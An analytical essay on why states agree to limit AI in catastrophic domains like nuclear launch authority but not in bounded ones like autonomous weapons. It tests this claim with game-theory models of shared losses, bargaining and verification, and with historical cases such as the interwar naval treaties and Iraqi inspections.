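# Why states agree to AI limits in catastrophic domains but not in bounded ones

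## The claim and how it can be tested

In arms control, states, often rivals, agree to limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. Governments have tried for more than a decade to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI), with uneven results. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have made less progress. A UN-backed conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a plan to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

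One explanation is that the scale of the danger makes agreement possible. Each state has a reason to accept a limit if an AI failure could destroy the states involved, but would rather keep the military advantage if they would survive the damage.

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued along these lines within days of the Biden–Xi meeting. Its article *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) held that an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons would be "far easier to achieve" than agreements on other autonomous weapons. Letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons risks mutually assured destruction. Non-nuclear autonomous weapons look more like ordinary military innovation. They can bring a decisive battlefield advantage, most militaries want the quicker response time, and the consequences of using them need not be on a nuclear scale.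 The group concluded that a state that already has such weapons has no incentive to promise not to deploy them, because it would give up that advantage.

The claim that states have no incentive to limit AI in bounded domains is probably too strong. A state can gain by giving up a useful weapon if its rival gives it up too, and states have sometimes made such deals. The defensible claim is that, other things being equal, states accept limits on a use of AI more readily when its failure could cause harm they could not absorb.

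The two cases that prompted the claim differ in more than the size of the possible harm. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous and offers leaders very little that they want. Autonomous weapons are less dangerous to the states that field them and offer a good deal. Comparing these cases alone can't show whether the size of the harm or the value of the weapon made the difference. The number of parties also differs. Two leaders agreed on the nuclear sentence, whereas the Geneva talks took place under a convention with 128 member states, any one of which can block a decision.

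### Catastrophic and bounded harm

Catastrophic, or unabsorbable, harm is damage so large that a state could not recover from it or offset it with other gains. Bounded harm is damage that a state can survive, repair or accept as a consequence of competition, even if it is grave for the victims. A weapon that kills thousands of people can do bounded harm in this sense.

US defence planners once set numerical thresholds for catastrophic damage. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara judged that killing 25% of the Soviet population, some 55 million people, and wrecking more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would destroy the Soviet Union "as a national society", as Payne (2023) recounts in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*. Another of McNamara's formulas used 30% of the population, half of industry and 150 cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* traces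 figures of this kind to "arbitrary assumptions" that McNamara and his staff made to decide how large a nuclear force was enough. The choice of threshold hardly matters for a full nuclear exchange, which would exceed all of them, but it does matter for most uses of AI, and two examples show how much.

The 2024 readout that contains the nuclear sentence also has Biden raising "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure, but it includes no joint commitment to stop them. A cyberattack that cuts a region's electricity for a few days does bounded harm, while the harm from one that disabled power, water and payments across a whole country for months might not be bounded. In both cases the victim bears most of the loss, which weakens the attacker's reason to accept a limit. The attacker has more reason to accept one if the target is a nuclear command system, because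 an intrusion that a nuclear power mistook for the start of a first strike could end in a shared loss, meaning harm that falls on the state causing it as well as on its rival. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that nuclear and non-nuclear systems are increasingly entangled, so that non-nuclear operations can threaten nuclear forces and the networks that control them.

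Drone swarms are also hard to classify as catastrophic or bounded. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unmanned weapons, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can add drones until the swarm passes any casualty threshold. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. The term "weapon of mass destruction" is loosely defined (one review found twenty definitions within the US government), and Kallenborn doubted that anyone could fix an exact threshold for a military response. He thought an attack by ten thousand drones on a civilian population might justify intervention, but one by two drones on a military base in an ongoing war probably would not. Even a very deadly swarm may not do more harm than a state can absorb, though. In a longer study, Kallenborn found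 that swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent.

The target can matter more than the number of drones. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says that India launched an attack of this kind during its 2025 war with Pakistan. So autonomous weapons are a bounded domain for most of the uses diplomats have in mind, but not inherently.

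An analyst who classifies borderline cases as catastrophic or bounded after seeing which ones produced agreements can always make the claim appear true. The analyst therefore has to classify them first, based on how much damage each use could do and who would bear it.

### What counts as an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Acton and his co-authors use the term in an older and wider sense, for "all the forms of military cooperation between potential adversaries" that aim at mutual security. The wider sense includes commitments of very different strength, which can be roughly ranked.

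| Rung | What a government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Describes its own policy or a view it shares with others | The 2024 Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear use |
| Political commitment | Makes a public promise that has no legal force | The 2023 US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI |
| Confidence-building measure | Takes a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding, without limiting capabilities | Regular contact between US and Chinese theatre commanders |
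| Treaty | Accepts obligations under international law | The ban on permanently blinding lasers |
| Treaty with verification | Accepts obligations and lets others check that it keeps them | New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026 |

Verification is the top rung. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance with an agreement, typically by detecting violations. Treaties, with or without verification, are the usual form of binding agreement. The three lower rungs are not legally binding.

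The Biden–Xi sentence is on the lowest rung. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considered it a win for US–China diplomacy that both readouts of the meeting included the same sentence, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The dispute in Geneva was over a much higher rung. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is undecided, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

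Much of the apparent pattern comes from comparing these two rungs. If statements and political commitments count, nuclear use has several. The United States, France, Britain and China have all issued policy statements promising human control over launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the bounded side has commitments too. The Biden administration launched its declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions*, and the declaration covers much more than nuclear weapons. A later US–China understanding also extends well beyond them. Under it, neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent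 says* (2026).

If only treaties count, neither domain has an agreement, because no treaty requires human control over nuclear launch and none limits autonomous weapons as such. The sharp contrast appears when a statement about nuclear weapons is compared with a failed attempt to start treaty negotiations on something else. If Biden and Xi had tried to write a binding text, they would have had to define autonomy, a difficulty the Center for AI Policy itself raised, and they might have stalled too.

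The ladder ranks commitments by form, which is an imperfect guide to their effect. CNAS counts arms control as successful only when states actually restrain themselves in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. By that standard, rivals can succeed through tacit restraint without a written agreement, and can fail despite having a treaty.

### What would count for and against the claim

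If the claim is right, agreements on any given rung should be more common where the possible harm is catastrophic, and readiness to agree should rise and fall with leaders' fear of catastrophe. Some evidence supports this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as signs that threats of such magnitude can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the reverse process, in which the concern that drove Cold War negotiators becomes harder to generate the longer several states hold nuclear weapons without using them. The September 11 example fits the claim poorly, however, because the United States survived the attacks, which makes the harm bounded, and governments cooperated anyway. The shock of an event may therefore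 matter as much as the scale of the harm.

Catastrophic domains without agreements would count against the claim, and strategic nuclear weapons are now an example. Since New START lapsed, they have had no treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In February 2026 there were no active negotiations to replace the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). A defender of the claim can answer that states want to keep their arsenals because they deter attack, while a machine with launch authority is worth little to anyone. That may well be true, but it explains the difference by the value of what states give up rather than the size of the harm.

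Agreements in bounded domains would also count against the claim. Many states have banned antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and permanently blinding lasers, none of which could destroy a state. Because the claim is comparative, one such ban does little to weaken it, but many bans on weapons that armies valued would weaken it a lot.

Some agreements commit states only to what they were already doing, so a count of agreements is weak evidence of what danger can make states give up. Several observers read the Biden–Xi sentence this way. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that agreement came easily because handing over the launch decision was something the two leaders "would never have considered anyway". It cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought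 AI for nuclear decisions. US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan also said at the time that the statement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand nuclear control to AI, The Edge Singapore reported.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the subject "low-hanging fruit" but notes that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost. As far as Ford knows, Russia still keeps it in service. He also sees some logic in autonomous nuclear warfighting once an all-out war has begun and speed is all that matters. A promise of human control may therefore require China and the United States to give up almost nothing today, but it may require Russia to give up something now,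 or constrain China or the United States in a future crisis. It would be hard to tell whether anyone had broken the promise because, as Kimball points out, the nuclear powers haven't agreed on definitions or a means of accountability.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could produce the same pattern, or part of it:

- States give up what they do not want: many successful bans, CNAS observes, cover weapons that were not particularly effective.
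- States limit what they can check: Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify the main obstacle as monitoring, which must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection.
- States act on stigma: modern bans on chemical and biological weapons build on ancient prohibitions of poison.
- A few strong states restrain the rest: *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage among the main aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and gives the example of the 10-to-6 naval ratio that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the world wars.

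Fear and verification can work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that even a grave threat may produce cooperation only if states can check one another's compliance. Fear would then give states a motive to cooperate, and verification would determine whether a deal is possible. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, adds a further difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses, and AI has many of those.

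The stalled talks on autonomous weapons do little to show which explanation is right, because nearly every explanation would have predicted trouble. The weapons are useful, and the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva include two of the strongest military powers. Full autonomy also exists mainly in code, as Kallenborn notes, which makes it hard to inspect. Better tests come from cases where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a weapon that could destroy a state but that militaries still want, or a ban on a weapon that militaries had found useful and that could not destroy a state.

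## Theory: how the size of a shared loss changes what states want

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument from fear precise. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to deploy a new military system. What they want from an agreement depends on the game they are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by deploying, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had deployed. An agreement would help both, but each would gain by breaking it. In a coordination game, each state prefers to match its rival's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are therefore both stable, and the states mainly need assurance about each other's plans. In a game that theorists call Harmony, each state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement.

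If fear of catastrophe makes limits easier to accept, it should do so by moving states out of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Enemies with a common interest

The idea that enemies share military interests goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They called "the recognition of the common interest" the essential feature of arms control, in a passage Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. The Stimson Center lists their three objectives as avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war came. Jervis notes that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. The new claim was that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate on military policy, where their conflict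 seemed sharpest.

Their main worry was the advantage of striking first. A peaceful state that expects an attack may attack first, because it no longer sees peace as the alternative. This is a coordination game in which the second outcome is terrible. The danger gives each side a stake in the safety of the other's missiles, since a rival whose forces can survive an attack has less need to rush. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote, "We can both suffer losses, and this fact provides scope for cooperation." He thought this shared interest didn't depend on trust. At the time, the superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons even though they had no treaty or right of inspection, and he supposed each held back partly because the other would resume testing if it didn't.

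One practical difficulty Schelling saw is that a satellite that warns of an attack might, a year later, look like an aid to choosing targets. Critics cited in *The Purposes of Arms Control* go further and doubt that governments can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising types at all. Schelling also warned that a measure narrow enough to analyse properly may favour one side too much for the other to accept, whereas the biases in a larger package tend to cancel out.

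A more basic objection is that a state can use a shared danger as a threat. Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Schelling advised that any nuclear use should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", and that destroying the target was incidental. The US defence official Paul Nitze later objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans six with twelve, until someone decided to strike first in earnest. Gavin finds little in the memo that was stabilising. Leaders who think as Schelling did may want to keep an option because it is dangerous.

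The defence of allies created the same temptation. The United States relied partly on the threat of nuclear escalation to protect Western Europe, and a perfectly stable balance might have made that threat unbelievable. Jervis answers that any fighting could escalate beyond either side's control, so the threat would still have some deterrent effect even if neither side would deliberately start an all-out war. If he is right, the allies' protection depended on a remaining chance of catastrophe, and the United States had a reason not to eliminate it.

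Jervis also observes that arms control made its greatest progress when the Soviet system liberalised under Mikhail Gorbachev. Nuclear war would have been a shared disaster before Gorbachev too, so the size of the loss can't explain the timing. The prospect of such a loss may have been necessary for those agreements, but it wasn't enough to produce them.

### A worked example

Suppose that when a state deploys a system, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, in arbitrary units. Each deployment also adds a 5% chance of an accident in which each side loses L. For simplicity, we add the risks, so two deployments carry a 10% chance. Whatever its rival does, a state that deploys gains 10 and adds 5% of L to its own expected loss, so it benefits from deploying as long as L is below 200.

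At L = 100, a state that deploys alone expects to gain 5, and its rival expects to lose 15. If both deploy, the prizes cancel and each expects to lose 10. Each state would rather deploy whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

At L = 1,000, a state that deploys alone expects to lose 40. If its rival has already deployed, deploying too raises its expected loss from 60 to 100. Each state therefore does better by holding back whatever the other does, and a treaty only formalizes what both would do anyway.

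The table gives one state's expected payoff in each situation, along with two variations at L = 1,000.

| Assumptions | Neither deploys | It deploys alone | Only its rival deploys | Both deploy | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, chance 5%, prize 10 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| L = 1,000, chance 5%, prize 10 | 0 | −40 | −60 | −100 | Harmony |
| L = 1,000, chance 0.5%, prize 10 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
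| L = 1,000, chance 5%, prize 100 | 0 | 50 | −150 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A treaty is most useful when L is a little below 200. At L = 190, it spares each state an expected loss of 19, while a cheat would gain only 0.5. Above 200, the treaty is redundant because neither state would deploy even without it. So a larger shared loss makes a useful treaty easier to keep only until L reaches 200. Observers who think the Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear launch required neither leader to give up anything are in effect assuming that L is above 200 in that case.

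### When high stakes are not enough

These results depend on numbers that governments would have to estimate. If a state puts the chance of an accident at 0.5%, its expected loss from deploying at L = 1,000 falls to 5, which is less than the prize, so it deploys. If both states make the same estimate, they are in exactly the same dilemma as at L = 100.

If only one state is confident, its position is stronger still. The cautious state expects to lose 60 if only its rival deploys and 100 if both do, so it holds back. The confident state can count on that restraint and has no reason to sign an agreement unless its rival offers a concession worth more than 5. A tenfold disagreement about the odds is quite plausible for a technology with no record of accidents.

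A larger prize has a similar effect. If a state gains 100 by deploying and its rival loses 100, a state that deploys alone expects a net gain of 50 even at L = 1,000, and the dilemma returns. A state expects to gain from deploying alone whenever the prize exceeds the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss, so disputed probabilities and large prizes can undo the effect of high stakes.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) covers both sides of this comparison. Thomas Greminger, the centre's director, argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation possible, and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate. He also quotes President Trump's view that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". If Trump is right, the prize is so large that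 a shared perception of threat might get the rivals to negotiate without making either of them stop racing.

Whether a state deploys also depends on who bears the loss. If an accident it caused would do 1,000 units of damage to its rival but only 100 to itself, it deploys.

The example also assumes that a second deployment is as dangerous as the first. Suppose instead that, at L = 1,000, the first adds 5% to the risk and the second only 0.5%. A state still holds back if its rival does. But if its rival has deployed, most of the danger is already there, and deploying too reduces the state's expected loss from 60 to 55. This is a coordination game, and a treaty is useful here because without one, either state might deploy only because it fears the other is about to.

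Even in Harmony, states might want a treaty as insurance, in case one of them later becomes more confident or the prize grows. The treaty would then have to hold in a prisoner's dilemma, so the states would need a way to enforce it.

### A threshold for catastrophe

Some dangers build up until states collectively cross a critical threshold. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett used a model of climate change to study treaties meant to prevent this. He suggests that the model could also fit other problems, such as space debris and antibiotic resistance.

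Each of N countries chooses how much to cut its emissions, q. Its payoff is bQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total of all countries' cuts, b is the benefit each country gets from every unit cut, and c determines how quickly costs rise. If Q falls short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, X. In Barrett's numerical case there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 600, so an equal share is 30 units.

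A country that does its share pays 450. If it cheated, it would cut only the 1 unit worth cutting for its own benefit, at a cost of 0.5. It would save 449.5 and lose 29 in ordinary climate benefits, for a net gain of 420.5. But its shortfall would also trigger the catastrophe, which would cost it X. So if X is above 420.5, no country wants to cheat while the others do their share.

An outcome in which every country does almost nothing is equally stable, because no country would want to make up the whole difference alone. The countries therefore face a coordination game, and a treaty can steer them to the better outcome. Barrett describes nature itself as the enforcer. But when X is between 50 and 420.5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma again, because the group would gain by avoiding catastrophe but each member would gain by cheating.

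An uncertain threshold weakens the deterrent. When everyone knows the threshold is 600, falling one unit short brings certain disaster. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 550 and 650 with equal probability, each missing unit adds only one percentage point to the risk. Cheating a little then seems worth the risk, and every country can reason the same way.

Barrett seems to overstate how much uncertainty about the threshold raises the loss needed for countries to coordinate on removing all risk. He reports that this loss rises from 421 to 8,703 when they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, but the payoffs in his model imply a much smaller increase. To remove all risk, the countries must cut 610 units, or 30.5 each. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 29.5 and adds five percentage points to the risk, so a loss of 590 is enough to deter it.

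The same calculation gives 3,150 for a range of 550 to 650, and 10,950 for 450 to 750. Even in the widest case, the group as a whole would benefit from removing the risk once the loss passed 153. Barrett's main conclusion therefore holds under wide uncertainty, though a narrow range does far less harm than he reports. In the laboratory experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an uncertain threshold also undermined cooperation.

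In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because he assumes that countries are neutral towards risk and so respond to the expected loss. According to a post on an LSE blog, however, doubts about the economic damage also make coordination harder.

Governments don't treat a loss from which their state could never recover as outweighing every finite prize. In Berlin, the United States was prepared to run some risk of nuclear war for the sake of a city. The economist Martin Weitzman did give catastrophe that much weight in the case of climate change, concluding that the expected gain from prevention is infinite if the odds of ever larger disasters fall too slowly. Barrett points out that every country should then act on its own, whatever the others do, which is Harmony again. But he also cites Kenneth Arrow's objection that Weitzman's assumption gives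 a human life infinite value, contrary to everyday behaviour.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, probably belongs with the uncertain thresholds. Nobody has established how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it, so no government can be sure that the next advance would be catastrophic. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine programmed to go off at a specified level of greenhouse gases would solve the climate problem. A widely accepted test for dangerous capabilities might partly solve the AI problem in the same way, by making the threshold clearer, if governments believed its results.

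A US–China agreement might hold even without the threat of a catastrophe, because it would have only two parties. In Barrett's model, a treaty among up to three countries can sustain full cooperation without such a threat. But he assumes that treaty members can commit to a joint response if one of them leaves, which military rivals may find hard to do.

### Agreeing on terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to asking which simple game an issue resembles, because most of the argument then goes into deciding what the states prefer. This approach also leaves out that, on almost every issue, states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. In the two-state example, the only possible deal is that neither side deploys. Real negotiators would have to decide what counts as deployment and which systems to include, and each side would push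 for the definition that suited it.

In Fearon's model, two states first hold out for different versions of a deal, and both are worse off for every year without one. Once either gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating. The deal holds more easily if the states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it and lose a lot when cooperation breaks down.

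A long future therefore helps enforcement, but it also raises the value of good terms, because a state will live with them for longer. This encourages both sides to hold out for the better deal. Suppose that the better deal is worth 1 a year and the worse deal is worth nothing, that each side loses 5 a year without an agreement, and that both discount the future by 10% a year. If neither gives way at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of one year. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected delay is ten years.

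The formula also gives the claim some support. If each side's annual loss from having no agreement rises from 5 to 50, the expected delay falls from a year to about five weeks. A large shared loss should make states settle sooner, as well as making the settlement easier to enforce.

A catastrophe may not work like this annual cost, because a state pays for an arms race every year, whereas its fear of an accident can fade if none happens. Enforcement also requires that the injured state be able to retaliate after a breach. If cheating could bring a catastrophe or a decisive lead, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter it. Fearon's result on delay is also not general, because he allows only two possible deals. He acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can offer any compromise in between.

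His model suggests another explanation for weak commitments on AI. States that don't expect to enforce a deal have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign something vague for political purposes. A statement about a catastrophic risk could therefore mean that governments are afraid, or that they have given up on an enforceable deal.

### A race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. No outcome in the model is worse than disaster, yet the teams still cut corners on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

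A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

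Disaster can become more likely when teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams and full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. This is awkward for arms control, which usually depends on openness. But the finding concerns information about capabilities, and evidence that a rival is keeping to a safety agreement could lower the risk.

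Whether a shared disaster restrains anyone in the model depends heavily on the level of enmity, so the model is less of a counterexample to the claim than it looks. In the two-state example, suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −L. Enmity on Armstrong and colleagues' scale is then 20/(10 + L), which is 1 when L is 10 but only 0.18 when L is 100. With enmity at 0.18, two teams with μ = 1 and no information choose complete safety. If they know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is about 17%, and it falls to 2% when L is 1,000.

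The teams in the model become more careful as disaster gets worse, unless they think losing is almost as bad as disaster. A government may well think that if it expects the winner to dominate it permanently. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it takes on when it cuts safety, so the teams have no dispute about probabilities.

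## Theory: why inspection can block a deal that both sides want

A treaty helps two rivals only if each would notice when the other broke it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why states sign so few arms control treaties. A state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it, and inspections cost very little compared with an arms race.

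In their view, the risk that inspectors will see too much stops states from agreeing. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If this is the main obstacle, the scale of a danger may matter less than what inspectors would see while checking it.

### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A wants to stop it. In every round they bargain over something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. A either proposes a division or ends the bargaining by taking a costly action. This could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which count as conflict in the model.

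When A proposes a division, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. B then secretly decides whether to spend money on trying to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not detect it, and B can try again. A never detects an attempt that B did not make.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either fights or puts up with it. Both outcomes are wasteful, so the two could gain from a bargain in which B stays unarmed and A gives it a larger share in return. In a "closed" deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites to catch cheating. Such a deal is possible if

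δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now.
- λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and k is its cost.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning the value it saves by avoiding arming or conflict.
- W is what B can expect over all future rounds once it has new arms, and V is what it can expect if A catches and punishes it. W − V is therefore the gain from successful cheating.

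The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward that cheating puts at risk. The most A can offer B for complying is the whole surplus, and B loses that reward if it succeeds in arming or A catches it trying.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so everything the two states will ever divide is worth 10 today, and let λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1. If conflict would leave A with 6 and B with 2, it would destroy 2, so S = 2. If new arms would give B 8, B's gain from cheating is W − V = 6, and τ must be at least about 43%. If the gain were 7.5, τ would have to be at least about 62%. If the gain stayed at 6 but conflict destroyed 3, a τ of about 20% would be enough.

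High stakes thus help a deal through S, because a more destructive conflict makes the deal more valuable, and hurt it through W − V, because a more decisive weapon makes cheating more tempting. Advanced AI could have both effects. Coe and Vaynman also expect a limit of zero nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating would shift the balance of power more. A complete ban on a catastrophic capability would need closer monitoring than a partial limit for the same reason.

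Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that detection must be even better when both states can arm, because the same surplus must deter both from cheating. With S = 2 and a gain from cheating of 5, τ must reach about 31% if only B can arm, but about 86% if both can.

### When conflict is too destructive to threaten

A more destructive conflict helps only as long as A would be willing to fight. The appendix also covers the case where A would rather let B arm than fight. A then cannot credibly punish B, because B can keep arming even after it is caught cheating. A deal saves only the cost of B's arming, so S shrinks to k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)], or about 0.36 in this example. Even if cheating is certain to be detected, a deal is then possible only if W − V is below about 2.3.

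The table extends the example. Each extra unit of destruction reduces what each side expects to get from conflict by half a unit, whether or not B has new arms.

| Value that conflict destroys | Would A fight to stop B arming? | Detection needed for a closed deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 43% |
| 3 | Yes | 20% |
| 3.5 | No | Even 100% is not enough |
| 7 | No | 99% |
| 10 | No | 61% |
| 17 | No | None, because B does not want to arm |

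At 3.5, A expects 5.25 from fighting and about 5.34 from letting B arm, so its threat to fight isn't credible and the deal collapses. As conflict becomes still worse, B gains less from new arms, because their value comes from the threat of conflict. Eventually the arms aren't worth their cost, and the states are back in Harmony, the game in which neither needs a treaty.

In this model, agreement doesn't become steadily easier as the possible harm grows, because there can be a range in which conflict is too terrible to threaten credibly but arms are still worth having. The width of that range depends on A's other options. A state that would never start a nuclear war can still impose sanctions or build more weapons itself, and if those responses don't hurt it too much, its threat remains credible.

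### What inspectors give away

If A's own intelligence can't detect enough cheating, B can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this an "open" deal, and it has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A detects cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that inspectors don't learn so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. B can also throw the inspectors out and start arming, so the deal has to be worth more to both states than these alternatives:

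1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A can expect from conflict after inspecting B, and V is what B can expect once it has shut the inspectors out again. In the first example, X can't exceed about 6.9. A would expect 6 without inspections, so the deal fails if inspections improve A's prospects by more than about 0.9. If conflict destroys 3, A would expect 5.5 without inspections, and X can't exceed about 7.4. Inspections can then improve A's prospects by about 1.9, roughly twice as much, before the deal fails. This is another way a more destructive conflict can help a deal survive.

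Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on short rounds, in which A can react before B gains much. In the example, the rounds are long enough for B to collect a reward before A responds, so even certain detection can fail to deter B from cheating.

The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors then have to look in more places. The trade-off also depends on what else they would find. An inspection could reveal much more of military value at a military base in a secretive country than at a civilian factory in a country with a free press.

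### Iraq and the interwar navies

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It nevertheless obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman explain this with the trade-off, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz.

US intelligence could not have monitored a deal without inspections. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections could have shown whether Iraq was complying, but these threatened Saddam personally. The security service that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate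 with coup plotters.

Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. US officials, largely unaware of these fears, took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. The United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam, and if it had reasons besides weapons, proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it. Either way, Saddam didn't open up even though he stood to lose everything in a war, because he thought he could also lose everything through inspections.

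The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the world wars, limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track construction. Britain's Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but they mattered little.

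The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Commercial aircraft factories could switch to making military aircraft, and conscription let an army expand quickly. Inspection could have worked, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War to the satisfaction of Britain and France. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

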